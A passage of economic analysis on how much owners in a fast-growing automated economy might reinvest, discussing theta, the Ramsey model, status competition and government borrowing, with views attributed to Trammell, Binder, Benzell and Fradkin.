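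Trammell expects the same pressure between countries. He thinks military competition could keep them racing even if each would prefer to be safer, and he finds this about as convincing as the reasons to expect slower growth. He thinks growth will more likely than not become ten times faster than today within the next fifty years, and he gives roughly even odds of growth much faster than that.

Competition for status can also lower saving. People who compete by owning larger houses or more land are competing through consumption, which is easier for others to see than reinvested profit. Rivalry therefore raises the reinvestment share only if owners admire productive capital or need it to defend themselves.

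The average share would rise in any case as the heaviest savers came to own more of the capital. Suppose half of the wealth belongs to people with a theta of 1.5 and half to people with a theta of 3. The combined net share would start at 48 per cent and reach about 60 per cent after ten years. It could never exceed 64 per cent, the share chosen by people with a theta of 1.5.

### Why Binder does not rely on one model

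Binder considered using Ramsey's model to decide how much his automated economy would save, but rejected it. The model requires values for impatience and theta, and he sees no clear way to choose either. He also doubts that such a model describes how people would save while the economy was changing so fast. So he tested a range of reinvestment shares instead of predicting one.

Benzell similarly says he advised GATE's developers to let users set the saving rate themselves, because the model's imaginary household does little except determine that rate, and does so unrealistically. Fradkin adds that the rate would be very different if a government launched something like the Manhattan Project.

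Their caution is justified, but the formula is still useful for testing claims about saving. Anyone who expects owners to reinvest 90 per cent of output for decades must believe that theta is close to 1, or that owners want something other than consumption. To expect the share to stay at 20 per cent, one must believe that the return would be low, that most income would go to people who do not save, or that theta is far higher than most studies find.

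A government could also change the reinvested share directly. Suppose owners save 53 per cent of output, and the government borrows a fifth of that saving to pay for transfers that people consume. If owners do not save more in response, only 42 per cent of output goes into new capital. But the government could not do this for long. Benzell points out that interest rates would rise sharply during such a boom and that most government debt is short-term. If lenders could earn 55 per cent a year by building machines, the government would have to offer them about as much. In an economy growing by 27 per cent a year, interest alone would then double the government's debt relative to output every two and a half years.
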